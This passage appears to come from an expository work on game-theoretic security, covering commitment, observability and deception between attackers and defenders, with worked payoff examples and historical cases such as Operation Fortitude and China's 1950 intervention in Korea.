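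Next, suppose she can commit visibly and her coverage leaves the attacker a larger gain than this minimum. She then has some protection to spare, so she can rearrange her coverage to protect each of the targets he likes best slightly more, while keeping them the ones he likes best. He still attacks one of them but is more likely to meet a guard, so the original coverage can't have been her best commitment. This rearrangement may require withdrawing protection from one target without affecting others, which is why the proof needs the condition on assignments.

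A simultaneous game may have several equilibria, but in these security games they are interchangeable. The defender's coverage from any equilibrium is a best response to the attacker's strategy from any other, so she doesn't need to know which one he is playing. He gains the same amount in all of them, so he would gain nothing by persuading her to expect one instead of another. Her payoff can still vary. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, she always guards the first of two targets, which leaves the attacker indifferent between them. She gets 1 if he always attacks the first target and 2/3 if he attacks it two times in three.

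Air marshals don't satisfy the condition, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. In principle he could travel as an ordinary passenger on one of the two flights, but that would work only if he committed to not intervening in a hijacking on that flight and the hijackers believed him.

An example with deliberately artificial payoffs shows how much this can matter. The defender has a single unit, which can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker gains 5 from target 1 if it is unprotected and 2 if it is protected, and he gains 4 from target 2 if it is unprotected and 3 if it is protected. He ignores targets 3 and 4 because they never give him more than 1. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1, which gives her 9 or 10, to one on target 2, which gives her −3 or −2.

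If the attacker can see the defender's coverage, she protects the first pair exactly half the time. Targets 1 and 2 are then both worth 3.5 to him, he attacks target 1, and she gets 9.5. Protecting the first pair more often would make him prefer target 2, so the other half of the time she sends the unit to places he won't attack. If he can't see the coverage, she has no reason to waste the unit this way, so it always protects the first pair. He then attacks target 2, and she gets −2.

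To find out how often the two games require different coverage, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. Payoffs were whole numbers between −10 and 10. For each game they computed a best commitment and then checked whether any attacker strategy would form a Nash equilibrium with it. When each unit protected a single target, such a strategy always existed, as the theorem requires. When units protected fixed groups of two or three targets and the attacker made one attack, the check failed in fewer than 6 percent of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available groups grew. This suggests that failures would be rare for the air marshals, who have many possible tours, most of them consisting of two flights.

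Real payoffs aren't random, and the test compares only coverages, not how much worse the defender does when the attacker can't see her coverage. In the guard game, her loss doubles even though the two coverages match.

Agreement is much less common when the attacker can strike several targets at once. In one of the counterexamples he makes two attacks against a defender with a single guard:

| Target | Defender, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded | Attacker, if guarded | Attacker, if unguarded |
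|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | −9 | −10 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The attacker always attacks target 1, because it is worth more to him than either of the other targets, even with a guard there. The defender is concerned with where he makes his second attack. An attack on target 2 is disastrous for her, and a guard there hardly reduces the damage.

If the attacker can't see the coverage, the defender takes his two attacks as given and puts the guard at target 1, where a guard saves 2, compared with 1 anywhere else. The second attack then falls on target 2, and her total is −10. If the attacker can see the coverage, the defender posts the guard at target 2 half the time, which reduces that target's value to the attacker to 3, the same as target 3. He breaks the tie in her favour and attacks targets 1 and 3. She expects to lose 1 at each, for a total of −2. A guard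 at target 2 is useful only as a deterrent, so the defender has no reason to post one there unless the attacker knows about it.

In the random games with two or three attacks, the best commitment was often not an equilibrium coverage, across a wide range of settings. Timing can also change the defence when each side chooses how much to spend instead of where to put a guard. In the model of *Skills, Efficiency, and Timing in a Simple Attack and Defense Model*, attacker and defender invest equal amounts if they choose simultaneously and unequal amounts if one moves first.

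### Forecasting the attack

An equilibrium in the simultaneous game requires the attacker to know the defender's payoffs and her beliefs about him, and the defender to know that he knows them. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) introduced a method that replaces this shared knowledge with the defender's own estimates and forecasts an attack by simulating many possible attackers. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua, 2012) applied the method to terrorism.

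If the attacker will see the defender's choice, she needs a separate forecast of what he will do for each defence she might choose. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) gives a simple case. An attack on a computer system costs the attacker 100 and brings him 200 if it succeeds, which happens with probability 0.8 if the system is undefended and 0.2 if it is defended. He therefore expects to gain 60 by attacking an undefended system and to lose 60 by attacking a defended one. The defender forecasts an attack if she does nothing and no attack if she defends. A successful attack costs her 200, so her expected loss from doing nothing is 160. Defending costs her only 100, so she defends.

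Wang and Neil adopt the sequential model because, as earlier researchers had argued, organisations usually install their defences before anyone attacks. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) makes the same assumption for a document-management company with 60 people and 90 computers. A competitor might try to knock the company's website offline by flooding it with traffic. The company works out a separate probability of attack for each set of security measures it could buy, because the competitor will see what it has bought.

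If the attacker can't see the defence, the defender uses the same forecast of whether he will attack for every defence she considers. This forecast is harder to make than when he can see the defence, because his choice depends on what he expects her to do, and she has to estimate that expectation. To do that, she imagines him analysing her decision, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. Standard game theory avoids this regress by assuming that everything relevant is common knowledge. Rios and Rios Insua instead have the defender continue for as long as she has information to use. At the level where her information runs out, she uses a rough guess or a distribution that favours no answer, then checks whether her decision is sensitive to it.

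In their example, an agency must put undercover marshals on all flights or on none, while terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking. If there is no attack, the agency's payoff is 80 with marshals and 100 without, because marshals are costly. A hijacking attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there aren't. If it succeeds, the agency's payoff is 0 with marshals and 10 without. If it fails, the payoff is the same as if there had been no attack.

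The agency believes that it faces a sophisticated group with probability 0.8 and a less sophisticated one with probability 0.2. It assumes that the first group will analyse the agency's own decision. It has no information about what that group thinks the agency expects, so it treats every probability of attack from 0 to 1 as equally likely and doesn't model the reasoning any further. It doesn't know how the second group reasons, and supposes that this group puts the chance of marshals at around 75 percent. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, the first group attacks with probability 0.84 and the second with probability 0.39, so the overall forecast probability of an attack is 0.75. The agency's expected payoff is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without.

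If *p* is the probability of attack, the agency's expected payoff is 80 − 8*p* with marshals and 100 − 72*p* without, so marshals are the better choice whenever *p* is above about 0.31. An attacker would have to reduce the agency's forecast of *p* by more than half to change its decision.

A wrong forecast does more harm in the guard game. Banks and colleagues note that adversarial risk analysis and the equilibrium with attacker types need not agree when the moves are simultaneous. If the defender forecasts an attack on A with probability 0.55, her best response is to post the guard at A every night, not three nights in four. She expects to lose 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 she would lose in equilibrium. If the attacker guesses this, he attacks B and she loses 1. If he can show her something that lowers her forecast to 0.45, she moves the guard to B every night and he can attack A unopposed.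 She would at least learn from the sensitivity check that a forecast this close to 1/2 is a poor basis for placing the guard.

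## When is it wrong to assume that the attacker sees a fixed defence?

The Stackelberg model assumes that the defender's choice is final and that the attacker observes it accurately and without using any resources. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, warn that small departures from these assumptions, such as noisy observation or partial commitment, can erase the practical difference between moving first and moving simultaneously. Their warning mainly concerns markets, and they recommend treating the model as a benchmark. Their own model of drones attacking tanks still assumes that the attacker observes the defender's exact probabilities.

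When one of these assumptions fails, the defender can lose two things: the benefit of leading, which is worth 1/4 in the guard game against a strong attacker, and her protection from deception. If she has fixed the guard's rota but the attacker can't see it, she loses only the benefit of leading.

### If the defence can still change

If a defender can go back on her announced defence, announcing it doesn't make her the first mover. She may also react to whatever the attacker lets her see in the meantime, as she did when he hid his better tools before the June review.

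Many defences are only partly fixed. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, distinguish capital investment in security, which can keep protecting a target in later periods, from short-term expenses such as police patrols. An attacker can use deception to change where the defender sends patrols, but not where it has already built walls.

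In the guard game, suppose a contract requires the guard to be at A on 65 percent of nights and at B on 25 percent, chosen at random, and lets the defender decide the other 10 percent. She thinks the attacker is probably strong, so she assigns the free nights to A, which raises its coverage to 0.75. If he convinces her that he is probably weak, she can move only those nights to B. A's coverage then falls to 0.65, and a strong attacker gains 1.05. He would have gained 0.75 without the deception, and 1.5 with it if she could have changed the whole rota.

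### If the attacker may not see it

Korzhyk and colleagues model a game in which chance decides whether the attacker observes the coverage. If a strong attacker has an even chance of observing it, covering A with probability 3/4 is still an equilibrium strategy for the defender. She loses 1/4 if he sees the coverage and may lose 1/2 if he doesn't. Her average loss is then 3/8, so she keeps half the benefit of leading.

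In other games the benefit appears only when observation is likely enough. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, use an example with two firms. The leader chooses a moderate or a large output, and the follower a moderate or a small one. The leader's profit comes first in each cell:

| | Follower: moderate | Follower: small |
|---|---|---|
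| Leader: moderate | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader: large | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower can't see the leader's output, both choose moderate output and each earns 6. If he always sees it, the leader chooses large, the follower chooses small, and she earns 7. Now suppose he sees it with probability *p*, expects moderate output, and chooses moderate himself when he can't see. If she switched to large, she would earn 7 when he sees it and 4 when he doesn't, or 4 + 3*p* on average. This is more than 6 only if *p* is above 2/3.

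Suppose instead that he expects her to choose large output, and so chooses small output when he can't see her choice. She could then cut back to moderate output and earn 10 − 4*p*, so she sticks to large output only if *p* is at least 3/4. Leading is therefore worth nothing to her when *p* is at most 2/3 and has its full value when *p* is at least 3/4. Between those values, she randomises.

Even a tiny chance that the follower isn't looking can change what the leader should do. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, show this with the following game, in which the leader picks the row:

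| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| Down | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

The leader gets only 1/2 in equilibrium if the follower can't see her strategy. If he can see it, she does best to play up with probability 8/9. He then responds with far left, and she gets 9 1/9. Playing down with probability 8/9 works equally well, because he responds with far right.

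Now suppose that he sees her strategy 99 percent of the time. If she always chose the mix that favours up, he would play far left whenever he couldn't see. She would then prefer the mix that favours down, which earns her the same when he sees it and more when he doesn't. In the only equilibrium, she tosses a coin to decide which mix to use. She gets 9.025 on average, slightly less than if he always saw her strategy, but she has to choose her strategy differently. A defender in such a game would draw up two rotas, toss a coin to pick one and stick to it.

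An attacker may also see only part of a defence. He might learn how often a patrol car is parked outside A without learning whether anybody is in it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) develops solution concepts for games of this kind, in which the defender in effect moves first on the part the attacker can see and at the same time as the attacker on the rest.

### If he sees it inaccurately

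An attacker who learns the coverage by watching sees only a sample of it. Suppose the defender covers A with probability 0.74 and a strong attacker watches for 30 nights. If the guard is at A on 23 or more of them, B looks like the better target, and this happens by chance 46 percent of the time. If the attacker trusts his count, the defender expects to lose 0.48, almost as much as if he had never watched. She can allow for his errors by lowering A's coverage to 0.65. He then picks B by mistake only 12 percent of the time, and her expected loss falls to 0.39.

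That calculation assumes that the attacker believes what he sees. The economist Kyle Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens when a follower also reasons about what the leader must have done. The game that Huck and Müller later used to test the answer, closely modelled on Bagwell's own example, shows how the argument works. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

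| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader: C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader gets 1.60 more from playing C than from playing S, whatever the follower does. The follower does best by matching her choice. If he can't see her choice, both play C and she gets 3.20. If he sees it perfectly, she plays S, he matches her and she gets 4.80.

Now suppose he receives a report of her choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. If he is certain that she played S, he treats a report of C as an error and plays S anyway. She can then switch to C and get 6.40, because he won't react. So there is no equilibrium in which she is certain to play S. If he is certain that she played C, he ignores the report and plays C, and she has no reason to do anything else. The only equilibrium outcome in pure strategies is therefore that of the simultaneous game.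 The argument works for any error rate above zero, which led Bagwell to conclude that even slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Suppose the report is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the leader plays S with probability 0.9 and C otherwise. A report of C is then equally likely to be right (0.1 × 0.9) or wrong (0.9 × 0.1), which leaves the follower indifferent between his two actions. If he answers a report of C by playing C five times in eight, and always answers a report of S with S, the leader is indifferent too, so neither gains by changing strategy.

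The leader gets 4.60 on average in this equilibrium. With a 1 percent error rate she gets 4.78, and her average approaches 4.80 as the error rate approaches zero. Van Damme and Hurkens also give a theory of how players select among equilibria, under which they select this one. But the game has another mixed equilibrium, in which the leader plays S with a probability equal to only the error rate, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone how much a small error rate would lower her payoff.

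Huck and Müller put the question to 120 economics students in Berlin in 1998, with 40 in each of three treatments. Half of each group led and half followed, for five rounds, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In the treatments with noise, the students drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether the follower would get a true or a false report. This is how many of the 20 leaders in each treatment chose S:

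| Error rate | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

Early play with 10 percent noise was close to Bagwell's prediction, but the leaders soon moved towards S. In an extra session with 10 percent noise and ten rounds, 3 of 11 leaders chose S in the first round and 9 of 11 did in each of the last three rounds. Most followers acted as if the report were true, and the leaders learned to count on this. In the noisy games, followers played C after a report of S in only 16 of 212 cases. Huck and Müller suspect that some leaders in the games without noise switched to C because they were bored.

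These counts come from the 1998 working paper. In the version published in 2000, Huck and Müller cover four variants of the game and again find no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. The leader had only two actions in both papers. Huck and Müller thought that with more actions, play might settle between the simultaneous and Stackelberg outcomes.

Theoretical work on learning is less encouraging. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Oechssler and Schlag (2000) studied many evolutionary and learning processes in Bagwell's example and found that almost all of them led to the simultaneous outcome.

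Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that the problem arises only because the follower thinks he already knows what the leader did, and so ignores the report. In practice he will usually have some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, which makes the report worth using. They cite a model by Maggi (1999) in which the leader has private information and the outcome is generally close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small, even in pure strategies.

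An attacker who doesn't know the defender's budget therefore has a good reason to respond to what he sees. Small errors in what he observes seem a weak reason to abandon the Stackelberg model, but errors as large as those in the 30-night count are a serious reason to do so. Neither kind of error lets him deceive the defender, because his mistakes about her coverage don't affect what she knows about him.

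### If looking is expensive

The defender can also lose the advantage of moving first when observing the defence has a cost for the attacker. If a strong attacker is sure that the defender has covered A with probability 0.74, he won't incur that cost to confirm it. But if he doesn't look, they are effectively playing the simultaneous game. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer credit Várdy (2004) with showing that any observation cost, however small, removes the leader's advantage in pure strategies, though a mixed equilibrium can restore it if the cost is low enough.

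Randomising doesn't always help. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) consider contests such as two pressure groups spending money to influence a law. The second group can pay to find out how much the first has spent. The first group has a single best level of spending for whatever it expects the second to do, so it has no reason to randomise. The second group can work out that level without paying, so the first gains nothing by moving first.

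*The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) extends the result and covers the standard Stackelberg model of two firms. In the earlier example of that model, if the follower had to pay even a trivial sum to see the leader's output, the firms would make 4 units each, instead of 6 for the leader and 3 for the follower.

Even when the first player's effort is predictable, observation can be worthwhile if luck affects the result. Morgan and Várdy contrast contests with tournaments, in which the second player can pay to see the result of the first player's effort. A long jumper may know exactly how hard a rival will try but not how far the rival has jumped. The second player therefore pays to look if the price is low enough, and the first player keeps the advantage of moving first. By the same reasoning, an attacker who can predict a defender's security budget may still want to test how well the locks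 work.

The kind of information the follower can buy also matters. In Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, rather than choosing between perfect information and none. If the leader is the favourite, there is a mixed equilibrium in which leading is worth even more than it would be if observation were free and perfect.

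The 2013 paper also finds that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational. This fits an experiment by Morgan and Várdy (2004) in which, according to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders kept their advantage when the cost of observation was low and lost it when the cost was high. Whether a cost is high depends on how much the attacker could gain by observing, which is little against a well-balanced defence. At 0.74, choosing the wrong target lowers the strong attacker's payoff by only 0.04.

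### When the players choose the timing

A follower who would lose by observing the leader's choice may arrange not to be able to respond to it. McAdams, in *Endogenous Timing of Moves in 2x2 Games*, gives an example with two US agencies, the Department of Energy and the defence research agency DARPA, which each fund research into either batteries or solar power. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1, with the Department of Energy's ranking first:

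| | DARPA: batteries | DARPA: solar |
|---|---|---|
| Energy: batteries | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Energy: solar | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

If the Department of Energy and DARPA choose simultaneously, both pick batteries, which are better for the Department of Energy whatever DARPA does. If the Department of Energy could go first, it would pick solar, DARPA would pick solar too, and the Department of Energy would get its second-best outcome instead of its third-best. DARPA can prevent this by asking Congress for its money now, because it then has to commit the money at once, before it could respond to the Department of Energy's choice.

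McAdams assumes that players can visibly bind themselves to move early or late. In the guard game, the result depends on what the defender can commit to. If she could commit only to a fixed post, she would rather wait, because the attacker would go to the other target. He would rather wait too, because a defender who saw him coming would go to the target he had chosen. If both wait, they move simultaneously.

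A defender who can commit to a coverage prefers to move first. A strong attacker who cannot display a commitment of his own also prefers this, since he gains 0.78 when she commits to a coverage of 0.74 but 0.75 when they move simultaneously. But observation costs can make the order of moves irrelevant. Morgan and Várdy show that in their contests, even players who choose when to move spend the same as they would if they moved simultaneously.

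### Why a defender may not want to be seen

In the work that Zhuang and colleagues review, the defender is generally right to let the attacker see her coverage when he already knows everything else about her. This can be wrong when she has private information, such as how much she values a target or how well her defences work, because he may then infer from her coverage where she is vulnerable. They cite a model by Powell (2007) in which the defender allocates her protection without regard to which targets are most vulnerable, so that the attacker can't infer this from what he sees.

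A defender may also want to hide how many guards she has. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues describe a police station with three districts to protect. If the attacker hits an unprotected district, the police lose 12 in either of the first two districts or 2 in the third, and the attacker gains the same amount. The station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half.

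If the police reveal their numbers and their coverage, they expect to lose 6 on days with one patrol and 1.5 on days with two. Suppose instead they always show one patrol and put any second one in plain clothes. On days with one patrol they divide it equally between the two valuable districts, and on days with two they protect both. The attacker can't tell which kind of day it is, and still does best to attack one of the valuable districts. The police still expect to lose 6 on days with one patrol, but they lose nothing on days with two.

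Secrecy works well here because the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. Guo and colleagues change one number, so that the police gain 8 if they catch an attacker in the third district. On days with two patrols, a visible commitment can now draw him there and gives the police 0.5, while secrecy still gives them 0. In both versions the police hide facts about themselves, and the attacker gains no new way to mislead them about his own strength.

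### Questions to ask about a real case

When studying deception, an analyst needs to find the last moment at which new information could change the defence, who has the authority to change it, and what they would have to see before doing so. If a published schedule has an emergency override, how fixed the schedule is depends on the rules for using the override.

To judge whether the defender benefits from leading, we also need to ask how the attacker would learn the coverage, how many nights he could watch, whether he would gain enough from watching to make it worthwhile, and whether he is so sure of what the defender will do that he would ignore what he saw. To estimate A's coverage with a standard error of one percentage point, he would need more than five years of nightly observations, so a defence that depends on his telling 0.74 from 0.76 is unrealistic.

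The answers may not change the rota, since the same coverage often works in both games, but they do change how much the defender should expect to lose. A defender who plans for a loss of 1/4 against a strong attacker should plan for 1/2 if she has no good evidence that he is watching.

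## How can an attacker mislead a defender who is still deciding?

So far the attacker has mostly watched the defender, but in this section she watches him before she chooses her coverage. They meet only once, so he can't build a false record over many attacks. The strong attacker who hid his better tools before the June review doubled his gain, but only because the defender believed what she saw. A defender who knows about the trick is fooled less often, and sometimes the attacker gains nothing by trying it.

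### Hiding a sign of strength

Suppose again that the defender in the guard game gives the strong type a probability of 0.8. A strong attacker needs bulky equipment to open the safe at A, and the defender will see it arrive unless he spends 3/8 on smuggling it in. A weak attacker has no such equipment and can't fake it. The defender looks for equipment and then sets the coverage. The attacker sees the coverage and picks a target.

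If the defender sees the equipment, she knows the attacker is strong, so she covers A with probability 3/4, and he gains 3/4. If she sees nothing, he may be weak, or he may have smuggled the equipment in.

He can't always hide it in equilibrium. Seeing nothing would then tell her nothing, so she would stay at 0.8 and keep A's coverage at 3/4, and he would have wasted the 3/8. Nor can he always leave it in view. Seeing nothing would then prove that he was weak, she would cover the targets equally, and a strong attacker who broke the pattern would gain 3/2 − 3/8 = 9/8. So he hides it with some probability *h* between 0 and 1. When she sees nothing, Bayes' rule gives the chance that he is strong as

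0.8*h* / (0.8*h* + 0.2)

Her best coverage changes when this chance crosses 1/2. If it were lower, she would always relax to the half-and-half defence, so he would always hide. If it were higher, she would never relax, so he would never hide. The chance must therefore be exactly 1/2, which gives *h* = 1/4.

At 1/2 she is willing to use either coverage. Let *r* be the probability that she relaxes when she sees nothing. The strong attacker is indifferent between hiding and not hiding when

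(3/2)*r* + (3/4)(1 − *r*) − 3/8 = 3/4

so *r* = 1/2. She tosses a coin to choose between the two rotas.

The defender sees the equipment 60 percent of the time and then loses 1/4. The other 40 percent of the time she loses 1/2, so her expected payoff is −0.35. It would be −0.30 if the attacker couldn't hide the equipment. She would also get −0.35 by committing to 3/4 at A without looking, so his ability to hide the equipment removes the whole benefit of looking.

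The strong attacker averages 3/4 whether he hides or not, the same as if hiding were impossible. The weak attacker's average rises from 1/2 to 5/8, because the defender can no longer take an empty street as proof that the attacker is weak.

A naive defender, who assumes that an attacker without visible equipment is weak, does much worse. Every strong attacker hides its equipment and nets 9/8, and the defender loses 1/2 every time.

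In this equilibrium, a cheaper disguise makes the defender more suspicious but doesn't make the strong attacker hide more often. If smuggling cost a fifth as much, the strong attacker would still hide one time in four, but the defender would relax only one time in ten.

A rational defender can still be deceived if she has good reason to think strong attackers are uncommon. Suppose she starts with *q* = 0.4. If every strong attacker hides, seeing nothing leaves her estimate at 0.4, and the half-and-half defence is still her best choice. The strong attacker therefore always hides and nets 9/8, while her expected loss is 0.5, compared with 0.4 if he couldn't hide.

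### Feigning weakness before a war

In the autumn of 1950, American and other UN forces advanced into North Korea. China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers across the border to stop them. The troops marched over mountain roads and hid themselves, their animals and their equipment by day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved when aircraft passed. In late November, the American command thought it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" and launched an offensive, which the Chinese army shattered.

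In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) asks why China didn't show its army when doing so might have deterred the advance without a fight. He answers that a strong state in a crisis wants its opponent to think it is strong, to get a better settlement, but also to think it is weak, so that the opponent is unprepared if they don't settle and have to fight.

In his model, two states dispute a prize worth 1. One of them knows whether it is strong or weak and demands a share. Its opponent can accept or reject the demand. If it rejects, it then decides whether to mobilise extra forces before the war begins. Mobilising is worth the expense only against a strong state.

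Some numbers that meet the model's conditions show how this works. A strong state wins with probability 0.9 if its opponent hasn't mobilised and 0.6 if it has. For a weak state the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. War costs each side 0.05, and mobilising costs the opponent another 0.15, so it mobilises only if it thinks the chance of facing a strong state is above 1/4. In one equilibrium, a weak state always demands 0.425 of the prize. A strong state sometimes demands 0.8, which reveals its strength, and sometimes copies the weak state's demand:

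| Demand | Chance of rejection | Strong state's payoff if accepted | Strong state's payoff from war | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.55, against a mobilised opponent | 0.595 |
| 0.425 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.85, against an unprepared opponent | 0.595 |

By making the smaller demand, the strong state accepts a worse bargaining position for the chance to surprise its opponent. In this case it would even prefer a rejection, because war against an unprepared opponent is worth twice as much to it as the settlement it asked for. Slantchev describes this kind of feint as an attempt to lure the opponent into fighting.

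As in the guard game, the deceiver hides just often enough to leave the other side undecided. If the opponent initially thinks strong and weak are equally likely, a strong state feigns weakness one time in three, so the chance that a small demand comes from a strong state is 1/4. Weak states benefit, also as in the guard game, because they could safely demand only 0.25 if strong states always revealed themselves.

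In this model, feints become rarer as the advantage from surprise grows. The opponent knows how much it could lose if surprised, so it mobilises on weaker suspicion, and the strong state has less to gain from making a small demand.

The Korean case fits the model loosely. China did at one point make a smaller demand, saying that South Korean troops could cross the old border if American troops stayed behind it. But an army that fears air attack will hide whether or not it wants to seem weak. Slantchev also accepts that the war may have been unavoidable by November. The model explains why a state that hoped to avoid war might still have hidden its army, but it doesn't show that China hid its army for this reason.

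### Hiding strength, bluffing and hiding a target

An attacker who bluffs tries to make the defender overrate him, the reverse of what China did. The weak attacker who borrowed a heavy drill was bluffing, and so is a weak state that makes the large demand. An attacker may also hide where he will strike while letting the defender know exactly how strong he is.

A defender can often expose a bluff by waiting for the attacker to do something that a weak attacker couldn't do or wouldn't find worthwhile. Hidden strength is harder to expose, because a strong attacker can usually do whatever a weak one can, including using simple tools. In Slantchev's terms, the absence of a costly signal doesn't prove weakness.

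Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Differential Games*, study hidden strength in its barest form, as speed. Two attackers run towards a circular area while a gun turret at its centre turns to face them. The turret stops an attacker by pointing at him before he reaches the edge. Both attackers are fast or both are slow, and the turret's operator doesn't know which. Anyone who moves faster than the slow type's top speed proves that he is fast, but moving slowly proves nothing. From some starting positions, the number of attackers who get through depends on which way the turret turns first:

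| First turn | Slow attackers | Fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 0 | 2 |
| Anticlockwise | 1 | 1 |

Normally a fast attacker should run at full speed, since every delay gives the turret more time to turn. Shishika and colleagues prove that from certain positions two fast attackers can do better by moving at the slow speed while steering as fast attackers would. The turret's operator then has to commit to one direction before finding out how fast they can move. If the operator guesses that they are slow, both get through, whereas only one would have if the operator had known their speed.

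In other positions, the attackers gain nothing by hiding their speed. If the same first turn is best against both types, the operator can make it without knowing their speed. Shishika and colleagues show that fast attackers can force the operator to gamble, but they don't work out how often the operator should guess each way, so their result doesn't show how much the attackers gain from it.

### Feints

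An attacker who wants to hide his target can send part of his force somewhere else. Hendricks and McAfee (2006), in *Feints*, ask how much he should send. In their model, the attacker and the defender each have one unit of force to divide between two places. The attacker's type is how much more he cares about one place than the other, and the defender doesn't know it. In the simplest case, only one place matters, and the attacker's payoff is his force there minus the defender's.

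Before the defender divides her force, she receives a report naming which of the two places the attacker seems to be massing at. The probability *p*(*x*) that the report names a given place rises with the share *x* of his force that he sends there, from 0 when he sends nothing to 1 when he sends everything, and it is 1/2 when he splits his force equally. So if he sends everything to one place, the report is certain to name it, and he can create doubt only by sending some of his force to the other.

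Hendricks and McAfee call the reports noisy if a small force attracts more than its share of them, so that *p*(*x*) is above *x* whenever *x* is below 1/2. Suppose *p*(*x*) = 1/2 + 4(*x* − 1/2)³. A tenth of the attacker's force then attracts the report 24 percent of the time. If the defender sends her whole force wherever the report points, the attacker's expected payoff is *x* − *p*(*x*), where *x* is the share he sends to the place that matters. His payoff is zero if he sends everything there, and it peaks at 0.19 if he sends about 79 percent. The report still points to the right place 60 percent of the time, so she is right to follow it. When reports are noisy, the attacker always feints in equilibrium, and always with less than half his force.

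If a small force attracts less than its share of reports, the reports are a good guide to where the larger force is. A small feint is then a waste, because the defender will almost certainly spot the main force. If the attacker always makes a large feint, the defender will learn to expect the real attack where there are fewer reports. He therefore has to randomise. Sometimes he sends everything to the place he cares about, and sometimes he sends more than half of his force to the other place and attacks with what is left.

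When the reports are almost perfect, the defender in equilibrium puts 3/4 of her force where the report points and 1/4 at the other place. If the attacker sends everything to the real target, he meets 3/4 of her force there and his payoff is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. If he sends just over half to the wrong place, the report almost always points there, so he attacks the real target with just under half his force against 1/4 of hers, and his payoff is again about 1/4. Hendricks and McAfee compare this feint to a play in American football in which the whole line runs one way and the quarterback jogs the other way alone with the ball.

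Better scouting therefore helps the defender only up to a point. When reports are almost worthless, the attacker's payoff is close to 1/2, because a token feint is enough to hide where his main force is. His payoff falls to zero when *p*(*x*) = *x*, then rises towards 1/4 as the reports become perfect, because more accurate reports let him produce a false one with a smaller diversion. This assumes the defender learns only which force is larger. If her scouts could also tell her that the two forces were nearly equal, she would have good reason to suspect a feint.

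In these games, each type of attacker wants the defender to mistake him for the opposite type. An attacker heading for either of two places wants to seem headed for the other. The guard game has the same feature. In most economic models of signalling, however, every type wants to look like the same one. For example, a firm that wants to keep rivals out of its market wants them to think its costs are low, whether they are or not.

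Hendricks and McAfee's main example is Operation Fortitude, the deception that preceded the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944. To make Germany expect the invasion at Calais, the Allies invented an army group under General George Patton, with plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames. They sent coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept, held real manoeuvres nearby and fed false information to known enemy agents. Even after the invasion began, they dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy.

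The German high command thought the Normandy landings were a feint and kept 19 divisions at Calais after D-Day. The deception kept helping the Allies after the attack had begun because Germany could still have decided, on any day, to move those divisions.

Hendricks and McAfee classify Fortitude as a small feint under noisy reports. That seems right if the feint is measured in troops, since most of the supposed army did not exist, but not if it is measured in bombs, most of which fell on the false target.

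One business example is the Tidewater pipeline, which a group of Pennsylvania oil producers built in the 1870s to get round Standard Oil's control of transport. They commissioned fake surveys so that Standard Oil couldn't tell which route to block, and the pipeline opened in May 1879.

### Lies that cost nothing

Feints use up resources, although rubber landing craft cost little compared with an invasion, and an attacker can announce a false target for free. If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, equilibrium theory predicts that the defender will ignore such announcements. If a message gave her useful information, she would use it to improve her own result, which would make the attacker's worse, so he would do better to send a message that gave her none.

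A feint avoids this problem because it ties up forces. If the defender ignored reports of the attacker's movements, he would stop wasting forces on the diversion. The reports would then point to the real target, so she ought to stop ignoring them.

Yet people sometimes believe lies that take no effort or resources to tell. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains this by assuming that some players reason in simple ways. He treats Fortitude as a message about Allied plans that took almost no effort or resources to send. The simplest defender believes the message. An attacker who expects to be believed will lie, a defender who expects a lie will believe the opposite of the message, and so on for a few more steps. The model also includes sophisticated players, who know how common each kind of player is and respond as well as they can.

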